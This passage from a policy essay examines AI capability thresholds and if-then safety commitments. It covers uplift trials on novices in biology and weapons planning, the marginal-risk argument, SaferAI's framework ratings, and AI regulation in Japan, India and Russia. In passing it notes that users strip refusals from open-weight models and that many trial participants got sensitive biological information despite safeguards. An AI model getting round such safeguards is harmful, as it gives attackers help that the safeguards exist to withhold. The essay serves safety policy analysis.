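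Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This null result is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

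There were also signs that AI helped modestly. Participants with AI did better on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In an analysis added afterwards, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices a little in the laboratory, but almost certainly didn't transform what they could do.

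AI made a much larger difference to work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

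These two results are compatible. A model can choose the right DNA fragments but can't do the physical lab work, and a novice may not notice when its advice is wrong. People with some training would have less trouble with either problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university-level biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

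Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked on the study at Amazon, addressed Cohere's complaint about the whole chain. They asked 527 people with limited training to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Except in the nuclear scenario, the plans covered acquiring materials, production and deployment. Some participants used only the internet, some used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then used the model to revise it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

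Amazon set its criteria for "material uplift" in advance. On at least one measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The model met this standard for radiological weapons but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. The standard is demanding, since a model that helped people only with new plans would fail it. But nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert guesses about what would have worked.

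Amazon's next steps are a good example of an if-then commitment. It added training data aimed at the radiological problem, updated its content filters and repeated the tests, and the model no longer exceeded the criteria. Cohere gave radiological weapons as an example of a risk that other companies merely "speculated" about. A no-regression test would not have flagged the improvement.

Cohere's two complaints about method are therefore out of date, although no single study yet combines the full chain with physical work. The results are mixed, but they support Cohere's suspicion that high scores on biology tests exaggerate what a novice can do in a laboratory. They also give developers behind the frontier some direct reassurance, because the best Russian model is roughly level with closed models from the first eight months of 2025, and Hong and colleagues tested models from about that time.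 This reassurance covers only laboratory work by novices and will no longer hold as the models improve.

A null result is also a poor argument against having a threshold, because without a threshold nobody can say how much help would have been too much. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A conditional promise partly avoids this dilemma because a company can make it before the evidence is conclusive and pay for most of the safeguards only if a test comes back positive.

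Cohere's objection is weakest for hacking, because hacking ability is now about as "measurable" and "observable" as Cohere wants. Researchers can test whether a model can attack a computer network by letting it try in a simulation, without recruiting novices. The British and American institutes did this with Kimi K3.

### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk gives a developer a reason to ignore thresholds even if it accepts all of this evidence. The argument goes as follows:

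1. Someone who wants help with an attack can already download a strong open-weight model, A.
2. That person will use whichever available model helps most.
3. A developer releases another model, B, which helps less than A.
4. The attacker keeps using A, so the release of B changes nothing.

If model A is already available, releasing model B adds only the help that B gives beyond what A gives, which is none when B is the weaker model.

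Leading developers accept part of this reasoning. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI and Meta include a risk in their frameworks only if it meets several conditions, including that it is "net new". The argument is sound within limits. If a Japanese company's AI model for business use is worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at every stage of hacking and costs as much to run, publishing it gives hackers nothing they would want.

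But h(A) and h(B) have to describe the same person doing the same task, and people differ in the languages they can use. An attacker who reads only Hindi or Russian may get more help from a model fluent in that language than from a more capable one that isn't. T-pro 2.0 is much better than its Chinese base model at Russian conversation, though no better at difficult reasoning. Fluency probably matters little for widely spoken languages, since the strongest open models already handle them and anyone can use a translation tool. It could matter more for languages with fewer speakers. The trials above can't show whether language makes this difference, because Hong and colleagues accepted only people with enough English to follow written protocols. A better test would give novices who work in another language either the local model or the best open-weight one.

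Safeguards can also reverse the ranking, since a closed model that refuses to help with a weapon may be less useful to an attacker than a weaker model that answers. This objection is strong when a developer compares its open-weight model with closed ones from OpenAI or Anthropic, but much weaker when it compares it with another open-weight model, because users can often remove that model's refusals as well. Even closed models' safeguards may not have been very effective in 2025, when 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite them.

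A cheaper model may also be more dangerous than a stronger one. Suppose that model A succeeds in 10% of its attempts at an attack and model B in only 4%, but B costs a quarter as much to run. An attacker can then make forty attempts with B for the price of ten with A. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, with A and 1 − 0.96^40, or 80%, with B. Running costs differ this much between real models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents an open-weight model that needs three to four times less computation to run than many models of its class. So a developer that relies on marginal risk should compare models' chances of success on a given budget as well as their average scores.

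The argument is weakest when many developers use it at once. Suppose the best public model scores 40 on some measure of danger, and two companies each have an unreleased model that scores 60. If both release their models in the same week, together they raise the highest public score from 40 to 60, yet each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change nothing because the other would still be available.

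Small increases also add up. If every company may exceed the best available model by 5%, on the grounds that 5% is negligible, the capability level doubles after 15 releases. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that the several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's for biology, prevents this.

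Marginal risk is still a reasonable defence for a developer whose model is far below the best open-weight one in every dangerous field. But the developer has to know that this is true, and general scores don't establish it. Reflection AI did examine Beam for dangerous capabilities, even though the model's initial training took only about 6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, a third of the European threshold and about the same as Kimi K2. Beam's technical report covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, and the security company Irregular independently evaluated its hacking ability. Reflection isn't among the twelve companies on METR's list, so a developer can evidently do this work without being one of the usual adopters.

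### Deepfakes, fraud and a foreign agenda

Some people accept that catastrophic risks are real but think other harms should come first. India's minister responsible for AI, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised in October 2026 to make deepfakes a major focus of the country's planned AI rules. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) quotes him calling them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society". India's existing guidelines also emphasise child safety and bias based on language and caste, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *India issues 2025 AI governance guidelines* (2025).

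CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports that analysts think India isn't yet pushing the frontier, so they see the spread of AI and its consequences as a more immediate concern. Cohere makes a similar argument for commercial reasons, putting its business customers' practical problems ahead of speculative risks.

A related complaint is that frontier safety is a foreign agenda. When the Carnegie Endowment (2024) gathered views on whether India should have its own AI safety institute, some people in industry and government asked whether India was considering one only because the West wanted it to. The complaint came up again after President Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary safety pact in September 2026. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports that industry experts urged India to write a framework suited to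 its own languages, scale and focus on applications, instead of copying the pact.

Deepfakes and fraud already have victims, whereas nobody has yet used a language model to cause a mass-casualty biological attack. Capability thresholds are also poorly suited to preventing deepfakes, because they are meant for abilities that models may acquire later, and AI has been able to make convincing deepfakes for some time. If an Indian developer copied an American framework word for word, the document would leave out most of the harms that the Indian government talks about.

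However, Indian officials and experts don't divide the risks as neatly as the argument requires. The experts in Rediff's report put large-scale cyberattacks and attacks on critical infrastructure among India's top concerns, alongside deepfakes and fraud. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, has warned that AI could enable cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation (Chatterjee 2026, *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*). A capability threshold for hacking would therefore address a danger that both she and the experts have raised.

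In his foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, Vaishnaw described dangerous-capability thresholds and if-then commitments as "practical approaches" to reducing severe failures. He also wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. He seems to see no conflict between this view of safety and the use of thresholds and if-then commitments.

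The best reply to the complaint about a foreign agenda is that countries that stay out of the discussion have even less influence over the agenda. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argues that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world and "India will inherit their answers". Developers could apply this argument to their own work. An Indian company knows better than an American one which local systems an attacker would target and in which languages a model's refusals are weakest. It could set thresholds for those dangers, which developers in California are unlikely to do.

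It is also unclear how much the argument influences developers. The speakers above are ministers, analysts and unnamed experts, and neither Sarvam AI nor any other Indian developer has cited these priorities as its reason for having no framework. Governments have to choose which harms to spend money and legislative time on. But a company that trains only text models can do little about deepfakes made with another company's image generator, so working on them is hardly an alternative to testing its own model. The cost of testing could still force a small company to choose between the two, but that is a separate objection.

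### The rating of twelve frameworks

A sceptic could also point out that the leading companies' frameworks aren't very good. The most detailed evidence is the study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The frameworks' median score was 18%, based on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas. Two researchers made the initial ratings, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary one, and two others checked them for consistency.

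The ratings covered only the text of the frameworks, so a company could score well while breaking its promises, or badly despite good private practices. Frameworks also earned credit for describing a process, whatever its quality, so a threshold set far too high could still earn marks.

Some of the gaps are basic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and almost none described how they would discover kinds of risk that nobody had listed. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero.

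Developers can also weaken a framework when it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. A developer behind the frontier could fairly ask why it should adopt a practice that the leaders treat this way.

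The main argument against giving up is the researchers' estimate that a framework matching the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%. If one company scored 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 80%, each would average 40%, but a company that copied the better half of each would score 80%. The estimate is probably a little high, because the highest of twelve ratings will often be one where the raters were generous. Even so, a developer that starts late can read all twelve documents and choose the best parts.

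The scores by area show where it could gain most.

| Area | Cohere | G42 | Median | Best practices combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 7% | 17% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 18% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 12% | 24% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 38% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 24% | 18% | 54% |

A company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks, the lowest such score for any area. This area includes setting thresholds and tolerances. The low score supports part of Cohere's case, because it suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this work well.

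Governance has by far the highest ceiling, and it depends least on frontier research. Deciding who can stop a release, or letting internal auditors check the decision, is ordinary corporate practice in other industries. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third overall and second on governance, behind Anthropic but ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so the high score partly measures how well G42 followed its graders' advice. But it shows that a company much smaller in AI than Google can produce a better document if it gets help.

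The low scores are therefore a reason to write a better framework rather than have none. They are also a reason not to copy a typical framework, with its vague promises. Cohere's doubts about biology research can explain its 5% score for analysing risks, but not its 7% for governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer or let auditors question its safety decisions without having a view on biological weapons.

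## Non-binding rules in Japan, India and Russia

Even a developer that doubts dangerous-capability thresholds may have to publish a safety document if its government asks for one. Governments in Japan, India and Russia have mostly asked companies to follow principles, with no penalty for those that don't (an approach lawyers call soft law). Companies in these countries then published principles of their own. They may lack capability-threshold frameworks because nobody with authority over them asked for any. Observers infer this from the resemblance between the official texts and the company policies, but no developer in the three countries seems to have given it as a reason.

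If the explanation is right, a company's document should contain roughly what its government requested and change when the request changes. Japan is the best place to check this because its government relied on guidance in 2025 and was drafting penalties by November 2026.

### Japan's promotion law

Japan enacted its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. Japan's Cabinet Office explains in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* that the country was behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens were worried about the risks. The government wanted to reassure the public without slowing companies down.

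Under Article 7 of the act, businesses that use AI must cooperate with government policy. Under Article 16, the state collects information, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and gives businesses guidance and advice. Neither article carries a penalty, as the news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). While officials were preparing the bill, the strongest sanction they considered was bad publicity. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Disclose Names of Malicious AI Biz* that the government would be able to investigate malicious cases and publish the names of the businesses involved.

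The budget followed the same priorities. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* lists more than 387.3 billion yen for developing a model for robots and other physical AI, and 1.1 billion yen for AI governance. A large gap is normal because chips cost far more than officials, but a ratio of about 350 to 1 suggests that few officials were assigned to read company safety policies closely.

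The act leaves the details to guidelines. The interim report that preceded the bill, by the government panels AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, recommended that the state write guidelines in line with the Hiroshima Process, an initiative on advanced AI that Japan began during its 2023 G7 presidency, and that companies cooperate. Two ministries had already issued the AI Guidelines for Business in 2024, built around ten principles that include safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Under these guidelines, companies that develop advanced systems should also follow the Hiroshima code of conduct.

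Company policies closely resemble these guidelines. Preferred Networks promises to disclose what a technology can and cannot do, much like the ministries' principle of transparency. Rakuten combines an ethics code, operational guidelines and governance, as a company would if it assigned staff to carry out the ministries' principles. Checking either company against the ten principles would reveal few gaps and give no reason to look for a capability threshold.

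But the resemblance doesn't prove that the government's request came first. Sony published AI ethics guidelines in 2018, before the Japanese government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. Fujitsu and NEC published theirs in spring 2019, too soon afterwards for the government's text to have been the only cause. Companies also help write the official texts. The seven members of the working group now reviewing the AI Promotion Act include the chief executive of ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. Japanese guidance therefore partly describes what large companies were already willing to do.

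### The Hiroshima reports

The Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in October 2023, is the part of Japanese soft law closest in subject to a capability-threshold framework. Its list of risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It recommends that developers adopt and disclose policies for managing risk, but not that they specify what level of a dangerous capability would be too high or what they would do if a model reached it.

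Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report voluntarily on how they follow the code. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the reports. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports from the first round, while its working paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), analyses submissions from 20 organisations. Participants included Anthropic, OpenAI, NTT, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks.

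One question on the form is how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, including unreasonable ones. Companies can choose their own method of classification, so Anthropic could properly answer by describing its capability thresholds, and Preferred Networks by describing its internal quality guideline and risk committee.

This does not fit well with the idea that companies simply write what their governments ask for. Japanese and American companies answered the same voluntary questionnaire in the same year, and only some of the American ones had capability thresholds to describe. Anthropic had published its framework a month before the code existed. The questionnaire let companies describe thresholds they already had, but gave the others no particular reason to create any.

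The OECD's questionnaire might still have had an effect if someone had followed up on the answers. A reviewer could have asked NTT or Fujitsu what test result would stop a release, and published the reply. The OECD's working paper examines how organisations approach risk management, transparency and other topics, but it isn't an inspection. The OECD designed the second version of the questionnaire to bring in a wider range of organisations, including companies that only deploy AI, so more companies will probably report. But questions that suit a bank with a chatbot are unlikely to cover a model developer's biological weapons risks in detail.

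### Claude Mythos and the limits of guidance

In December 2025, Japan adopted its first AI Basic Plan, which guides government policy under the 2025 act. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that a draft revision of June 2026 highlights the growing danger of cyberattacks that use AI, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The draft's main proposed remedy is closer cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers.

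That remedy suggests that Japanese officials thought of dangerous capabilities as something foreign companies had. If the danger comes from an American model, the government has good reason to get information from Anthropic and from American and British testers, but much less reason to ask Preferred Networks how well PLaMo can hack. The draft plan was one of the government's first responses to a specific dangerous model, and it gave Japanese developers nothing new to do.

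Some businesses also refused to cooperate when the government used Article 16 to investigate, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), which covers a working group's outline of a new law. Under a voluntary system, the government can't learn much about a company that declines to answer. The working group didn't name the businesses or identify the investigations, so the businesses may have been Japanese, foreign or both.

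Members of the working group raised a related problem at their first meeting, on 28 October 2026. Article 16 applies once someone's rights have been infringed, so it is unclear whether officials can demand a report when harm is only likely. A capability-threshold framework is meant for that earlier period, after a developer has found a dangerous ability and before anyone has used it. One member thought some disclosure might now have to become a legal duty.

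### The draft amendment of November 2026

On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill to amend the act. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. A longer version of the Jiji report, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), adds that operators would have to report serious incidents, and that the government could make recommendations, issue orders and punish businesses that disobeyed them. 新浪网's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, lists loss of control over AI among the threats that prompted the bill.

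Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, puts the bill's penalties at up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses and up to a year in prison for individuals. The article also reports that officials could inspect company premises and publicly name companies that ignored a recommendation or an order. It is a secondary source, and neither the Jiji reports nor the working group's outline of 18 November gives the size of the penalties. The figures could also change because the bill isn't final. The government plans to submit it to parliament in 2027.

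The enforcement would work in stages. Suppose a provider's model helps criminals break into a hospital network:

1. The provider reports the incident, or the government demands information about it.
2. Officials find the safeguards inadequate and recommend a change, such as checking the identity of users who ask for hacking tools.
3. If the provider doesn't make the change, the government orders it to.
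4. If the provider disobeys the order, it can face a fine or its staff can face prison. False reporting is also punishable.

The working group calls this an indirect penalty. It considers regulating the development or use of AI as such inappropriate, so a company that neglected its safeguards would break its duty but would not be punished unless it also defied the government. Under an if-then commitment, the developer decides before release which test result requires which safeguard, whereas under the Japanese draft the government could decide that afterwards, case by case.

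A fine of 100 million yen is trivial for a large American developer. Possible prison sentences, public naming and the information inspectors could obtain would matter more. The fine would be significant for a small Japanese developer, but the bill may not apply to such a company.

### Which developers the draft would cover

The working group began by dividing AI systems into those above and below some level of performance, and risks into a few specified ones and all others. The specified risks are misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption. Only these risks from high-performance AI would need a binding law, and existing laws and guidelines would deal with all other cases.

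A provider would be covered only if its AI could play a core part in causing severe harm and people in Japan used it to a certain extent. The same conditions would apply to foreign and Japanese companies. The working group may exempt services designed to carry little risk, such as those built for one narrow purpose.

The draft's threshold determines who is covered, whereas a capability threshold would determine what a developer must do when a model becomes more dangerous. The working group hasn't set a number for it. The group looked at the compute thresholds in European and Californian law, but one member objected that the compute needed for a given ability will fall over time, and wanted to measure abilities as well. The objection is sound, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains from post-training showed.

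The table shows how the two conditions apply to several providers. The entries for the American companies and DeepSeek are based on reporting about the draft, and the others are inferences.

| Provider | Could its AI play a core part in severe harm? | Enough use in Japan? | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Probably | Probably | Probably |
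| Sakana AI | Possibly, for hacking | Unclear | Unclear |
| Preferred Networks | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |
| A shop with a chatbot built on GPT | Only through OpenAI's model | Possibly | Probably not |

Sakana AI is the hardest case. The working group thinks the upstream provider should normally take the safety measures, and it is wary of placing the same duties on a company that merely builds another provider's model into its own service. Sakana's Fugu also passes work to other companies' models, but it does more than embed one. It combines several, and Sakana sells it partly on the claim that the combination gets better results than any of them alone.

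If the law did cover Sakana, some of the duties would be familiar. Faisal reports that providers of AI with offensive hacking abilities would have to verify users and refuse requests that amount to attacks, and Sakana already vets customers for its cybersecurity system. The bigger changes would be having to report incidents and possibly facing inspectors who could ask why Sakana chose those safeguards.

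The condition about use in Japan is a poor measure of danger, and developers shouldn't treat it as one. A model with only a hundred Japanese users could still help one of them attack a power company, and a criminal abroad could attack Japan with a model that nobody in Japan uses. The working group wants the condition so that companies can tell whether they have legal duties in Japan, which is reasonable for a law that officials have to enforce.

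Open-weight models may also fall outside the draft. The working group's outline applies to companies that provide information-processing services using AI, and a company that only publishes weights doesn't obviously provide a service. Kyodo's broader description mentions companies that develop as well as operate high-performance AI. Members of the group had asked what to do about open-weight models whose developer is unknown, but the outline doesn't settle this.

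Even a Japanese developer covered by the law could probably comply without a capability-threshold framework, because nothing reported about the draft would require companies to publish thresholds or say in advance what would make them stop. The best reason to expect some movement toward such frameworks is the role planned for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which would test AI systems' capabilities and judge whether their safeguards are good enough. To judge this consistently, the institute would need a standard that ties capabilities to safeguards, and a developer that knew the standard could fairly easily write a framework around it.

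The AI Guidelines for Business will still apply to developers below the line. An expert group has been revising the guidelines' section on AI risks since August 2026, and in three meetings it moved from a list of risks to a draft classification, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The officials' papers for all three meetings are not public. For most Japanese developers, this revision may matter more than the bill, because if the guidelines included a sentence about testing for dangerous abilities, it would apply to them directly.

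### What companies asked for

On 11 November 2026 the working group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SoftBank's language-model developer, SB Intuitions) and from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It asked all six how they viewed AI risks, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, what they did about them, and what rules they thought necessary. The answers allow a better comparison than the Hiroshima reports because the companies knew a binding law might follow.

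Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts by AI companies were not enough. It supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models, including reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also proposed that a report under the Hiroshima Process should count towards the legal reporting duty, so that one evaluation and one report would be valid in several countries. Anthropic already publishes risk reports, so such a law would add relatively little to its work and would bind its competitors too.

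Google asked the government to avoid rigid rules and duties that apply before release. It wanted any incident reporting limited mainly to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted the safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its country or whether it publishes its weights. If the government adopted that last suggestion, Preferred Networks and Sber would have duties, as would OpenAI.

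SB Intuitions focused on how the law would affect a domestic company. It asked the government to request only necessary information and not to burden companies excessively when they have to disclose trade secrets. It also warned that Japanese companies would be disproportionately burdened if the rules didn't apply to services run from abroad. As reported, SB Intuitions neither objected to thresholds nor argued that its models were too weak to need them.

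Sakana AI's submission would be the most useful here because the company has a strong system and no framework, but neither that submission nor OpenAI's is public.

The working group's outline a week later overlapped with many of these requests. It covers foreign providers, protects trade secrets and aims for consistency with other countries' rules. This supports the view that Japanese rules partly reflect what companies will accept. It also shows that American developers now help shape the rules that will apply to Japanese developers. Anthropic, at least, asked for something close to the reports it already writes.

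### India's guidelines and the New Delhi promises

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Their seven principles include trust, fairness, accountability and "innovation over restraint". Under the last, responsible innovation should take priority over caution when other things are equal. A company that followed this principle would find it hard to justify a condition for halting development, which is the most cautious part of a capability-threshold framework.

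Besides stating values, the guidelines discuss risks including loss of control and threats to national security. The ministry also wants companies to set up a way for people to complain and to publish transparency reports on possible harm to individuals and society in India. Companies may give sensitive parts of a report to regulators in confidence. An Indian developer could include a full set of hacking and biology tests in its report, but a report that covered only bias in Hindi and errors in medical advice would also meet the ministry's request.

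Indian developers were again invited to make voluntary commitments in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Several of them, including Sarvam AI, joined leading foreign companies in promising to share anonymised findings on how people use AI that would help governments make policy on jobs and skills, and to improve the testing of AI in more languages and cultural settings. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these did not include setting thresholds.

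Sarvam's participation is the best Indian evidence that companies respond to the request they receive. Sarvam was willing to make a public commitment alongside frontier developers, so it can't have been opposed to commitments in general, but this one had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. Testing in more languages could become relevant to safety if Sarvam measured whether its models refuse harmful requests as reliably in Tamil or Bengali as in English. The commitment doesn't require this, and a test of translation quality would also satisfy it.

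The Indian government has tried firmer measures. In March 2024, the ministry issued an advisory that platforms should get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. After start-ups and investors complained, it replaced the advisory within about two weeks with one that did not require permission. If the requirement had stayed, companies would have needed some way to show that a model was reliable enough. But the ministry had not defined "unreliable", so the requirement would probably have led to disputes over individual products that had little to do with dangerous capabilities.

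India introduced binding rules first for deepfakes, which its ministers talk about more often. Since February 2026, platforms have had to label AI-generated audio and video. The wider rules that Ashwini Vaishnaw promised in October would also focus on deepfakes. Such rules wouldn't lead Sarvam to write a capability-threshold framework either, because a fine for failing to label a video gives a developer a reason to build a labelling tool but not to do more biology or hacking tests.

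### Russia's ethics code

Russia's main non-binding text is the AI Ethics Code (*Кодекс этики в сфере ИИ*), which a group of companies including Sber and Yandex signed at a forum in Moscow in October 2021. An alliance of large technology companies had prepared it with government bodies, and hundreds of organisations have since joined. The code applies only to civilian AI and mostly covers familiar values such as putting people first, avoiding discrimination, protecting data and telling users when they are talking to a machine.

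One clause is close to the concerns of frontier developers. Under the heading of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, the code recommends that signatories cooperate in identifying how someone might build a general AI system and in preventing the threats it could pose. It adds that the state should control the use of such systems. Sber and Yandex signed this text three years before Anthropic introduced its threshold for automated AI research.

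The clause names a danger but gives signatories no test to run and no level of self-improvement that would count as a warning. The state decides what to do, and it has not published any thresholds under the code. Sber could comply with the clause, develop a model that speeds up its own researchers tenfold, and have no duty to tell anyone.

The code relies mostly on its signatories to carry it out. Each appoints someone responsible for ethics, and a commission interprets the code and collects examples of good and bad practice. Andrey Neznamov, a manager at Sber, has chaired the commission. Sber is Russia's largest AI developer, so its staff have relevant expertise, but choosing a chair from there makes the main body overseeing the code dependent on the companies it oversees. The state is also Sber's majority shareholder. If Russian officials worry about what GigaChat can do, they can ask the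 bank privately, so outsiders can't tell from the absence of a published framework whether officials have looked into it.

The Russian government was working on a draft AI law in 2026. Whether the law affects safety frameworks will depend much more on its contents than on its legal force. Developers could still ignore dangerous capabilities if the law only covered labelling, liability or the use of Russian models in public services, but not if it required them to test a model's hacking ability before release.

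### Culture and the wording of the request

Culture probably explains some of this, because a company used to settling problems privately with a ministry has less use for a public commitment, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between principles and thresholds. Some people would explain all of it by culture, arguing that Japanese companies prefer broad consensus to public if-then promises, Indian companies dislike foreign rules, and Russian companies leave security to the state.

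American companies also began with principles. Google published its AI Principles in 2018 and its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Its national culture hadn't changed in those six years, but its models had become much more capable and governments had begun to ask about specific dangers. Fujitsu started with a similar kind of document, publishing its ethics principles about a year after Google's.

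Companies from the same country also disagreed at the hearing in Tokyo. Anthropic wanted binding oversight, while Google, also American, wanted to keep it light. SB Intuitions, a Japanese company, shared much of Google's concern about burdensome reports. The Japanese government went from a law without penalties to a draft with possible prison terms in eighteen months. The best models became much better at hacking in that time, whereas national culture can't have changed so fast.

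The lack of binding rules also can't fully explain the difference, since American frameworks were voluntary too. No law required Anthropic to publish one in 2023. The texts differ more in their requests than in how binding they are.

| Text | Dangerous abilities it names | Thresholds | If a company ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian AI Ethics Code (2021) | Self-improving and general AI | None | No legal penalty |
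| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Weapons, hacking, self-replication | None | No legal penalty |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Severe risks, which companies define | Companies must set them | No legal penalty |
| Indian guidelines (2025) | Loss of control, among wider harms | None | No legal penalty |
| New Delhi promises (2026) | None | None | No legal penalty |
| Japanese draft amendment (2026) | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | A performance level for coverage, not yet set | Orders, then fines or prison |

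The Seoul commitments, like the Hiroshima code, the Indian guidelines and the Russian code, are not legally binding, yet twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework. Some would have done so anyway, but no company in Japan, India or Russia is known to have produced one in response to the other three texts.

Developers in these countries also face less scrutiny. A voluntary promise works mainly because breaking it is embarrassing, so it does little to constrain a company that nobody is watching. When Anthropic weakens a promise, researchers compare the versions line by line and journalists report the change. But the Future of Life Institute's safety index includes no Japanese, Indian or Russian company, and hardly anyone abroad would notice if Preferred Networks deleted its principle on risk.

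Japan has a form of soft law that could address both problems. In 2026 the Prime Minister's Office of Japan drafted the *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, which covers the data that companies use to train generative AI. Its method comes from Japanese corporate governance. A company can follow the code or publicly explain why it doesn't, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data*. The code isn't binding, but it specifies the information companies should disclose, so outsiders can see when a company has neither disclosed it nor explained why.

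The government could use the same method for dangerous capabilities by asking each developer to publish thresholds for hacking and biological weapons, along with its test results, or to explain why it has none. Preferred Networks might reply that PLaMo is too weak to need thresholds, and it would then have to explain how it knows. If Sakana replied that its suppliers test their own models, readers could ask who tests the combination. Developers could reply vaguely, as they can under any code of this kind. But a developer could answer in a few pages, which would be on record when it released a stronger model.

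## Laws, summits and trade partners that ask for a framework

A few companies outside the leading group have been asked directly for a framework, and most have not produced one. Nine of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments are from outside the United States. By December 2025, only three of the nine (Cohere, G42 and Naver) had published a framework, compared with nine of the eleven American signatories. Eight of the American companies had set capability thresholds, while G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was the only non-American signatory to do so.

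Laws that require safety documents might be harder to ignore than summit pledges, but their cut-offs exclude almost every developer behind the frontier.

### Whom the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest cut-off, 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate models below it. A provider that offers such a model in Europe must assess and reduce its risks, wherever the company is based. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of that code, commits signatories to adopting a "Safety and Security Framework". Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

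The European document resembles a capability-threshold framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, explain how these guide their decisions, and leave a safety margin in case a safeguard fails. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they must also state who in the company oversees risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is sound.

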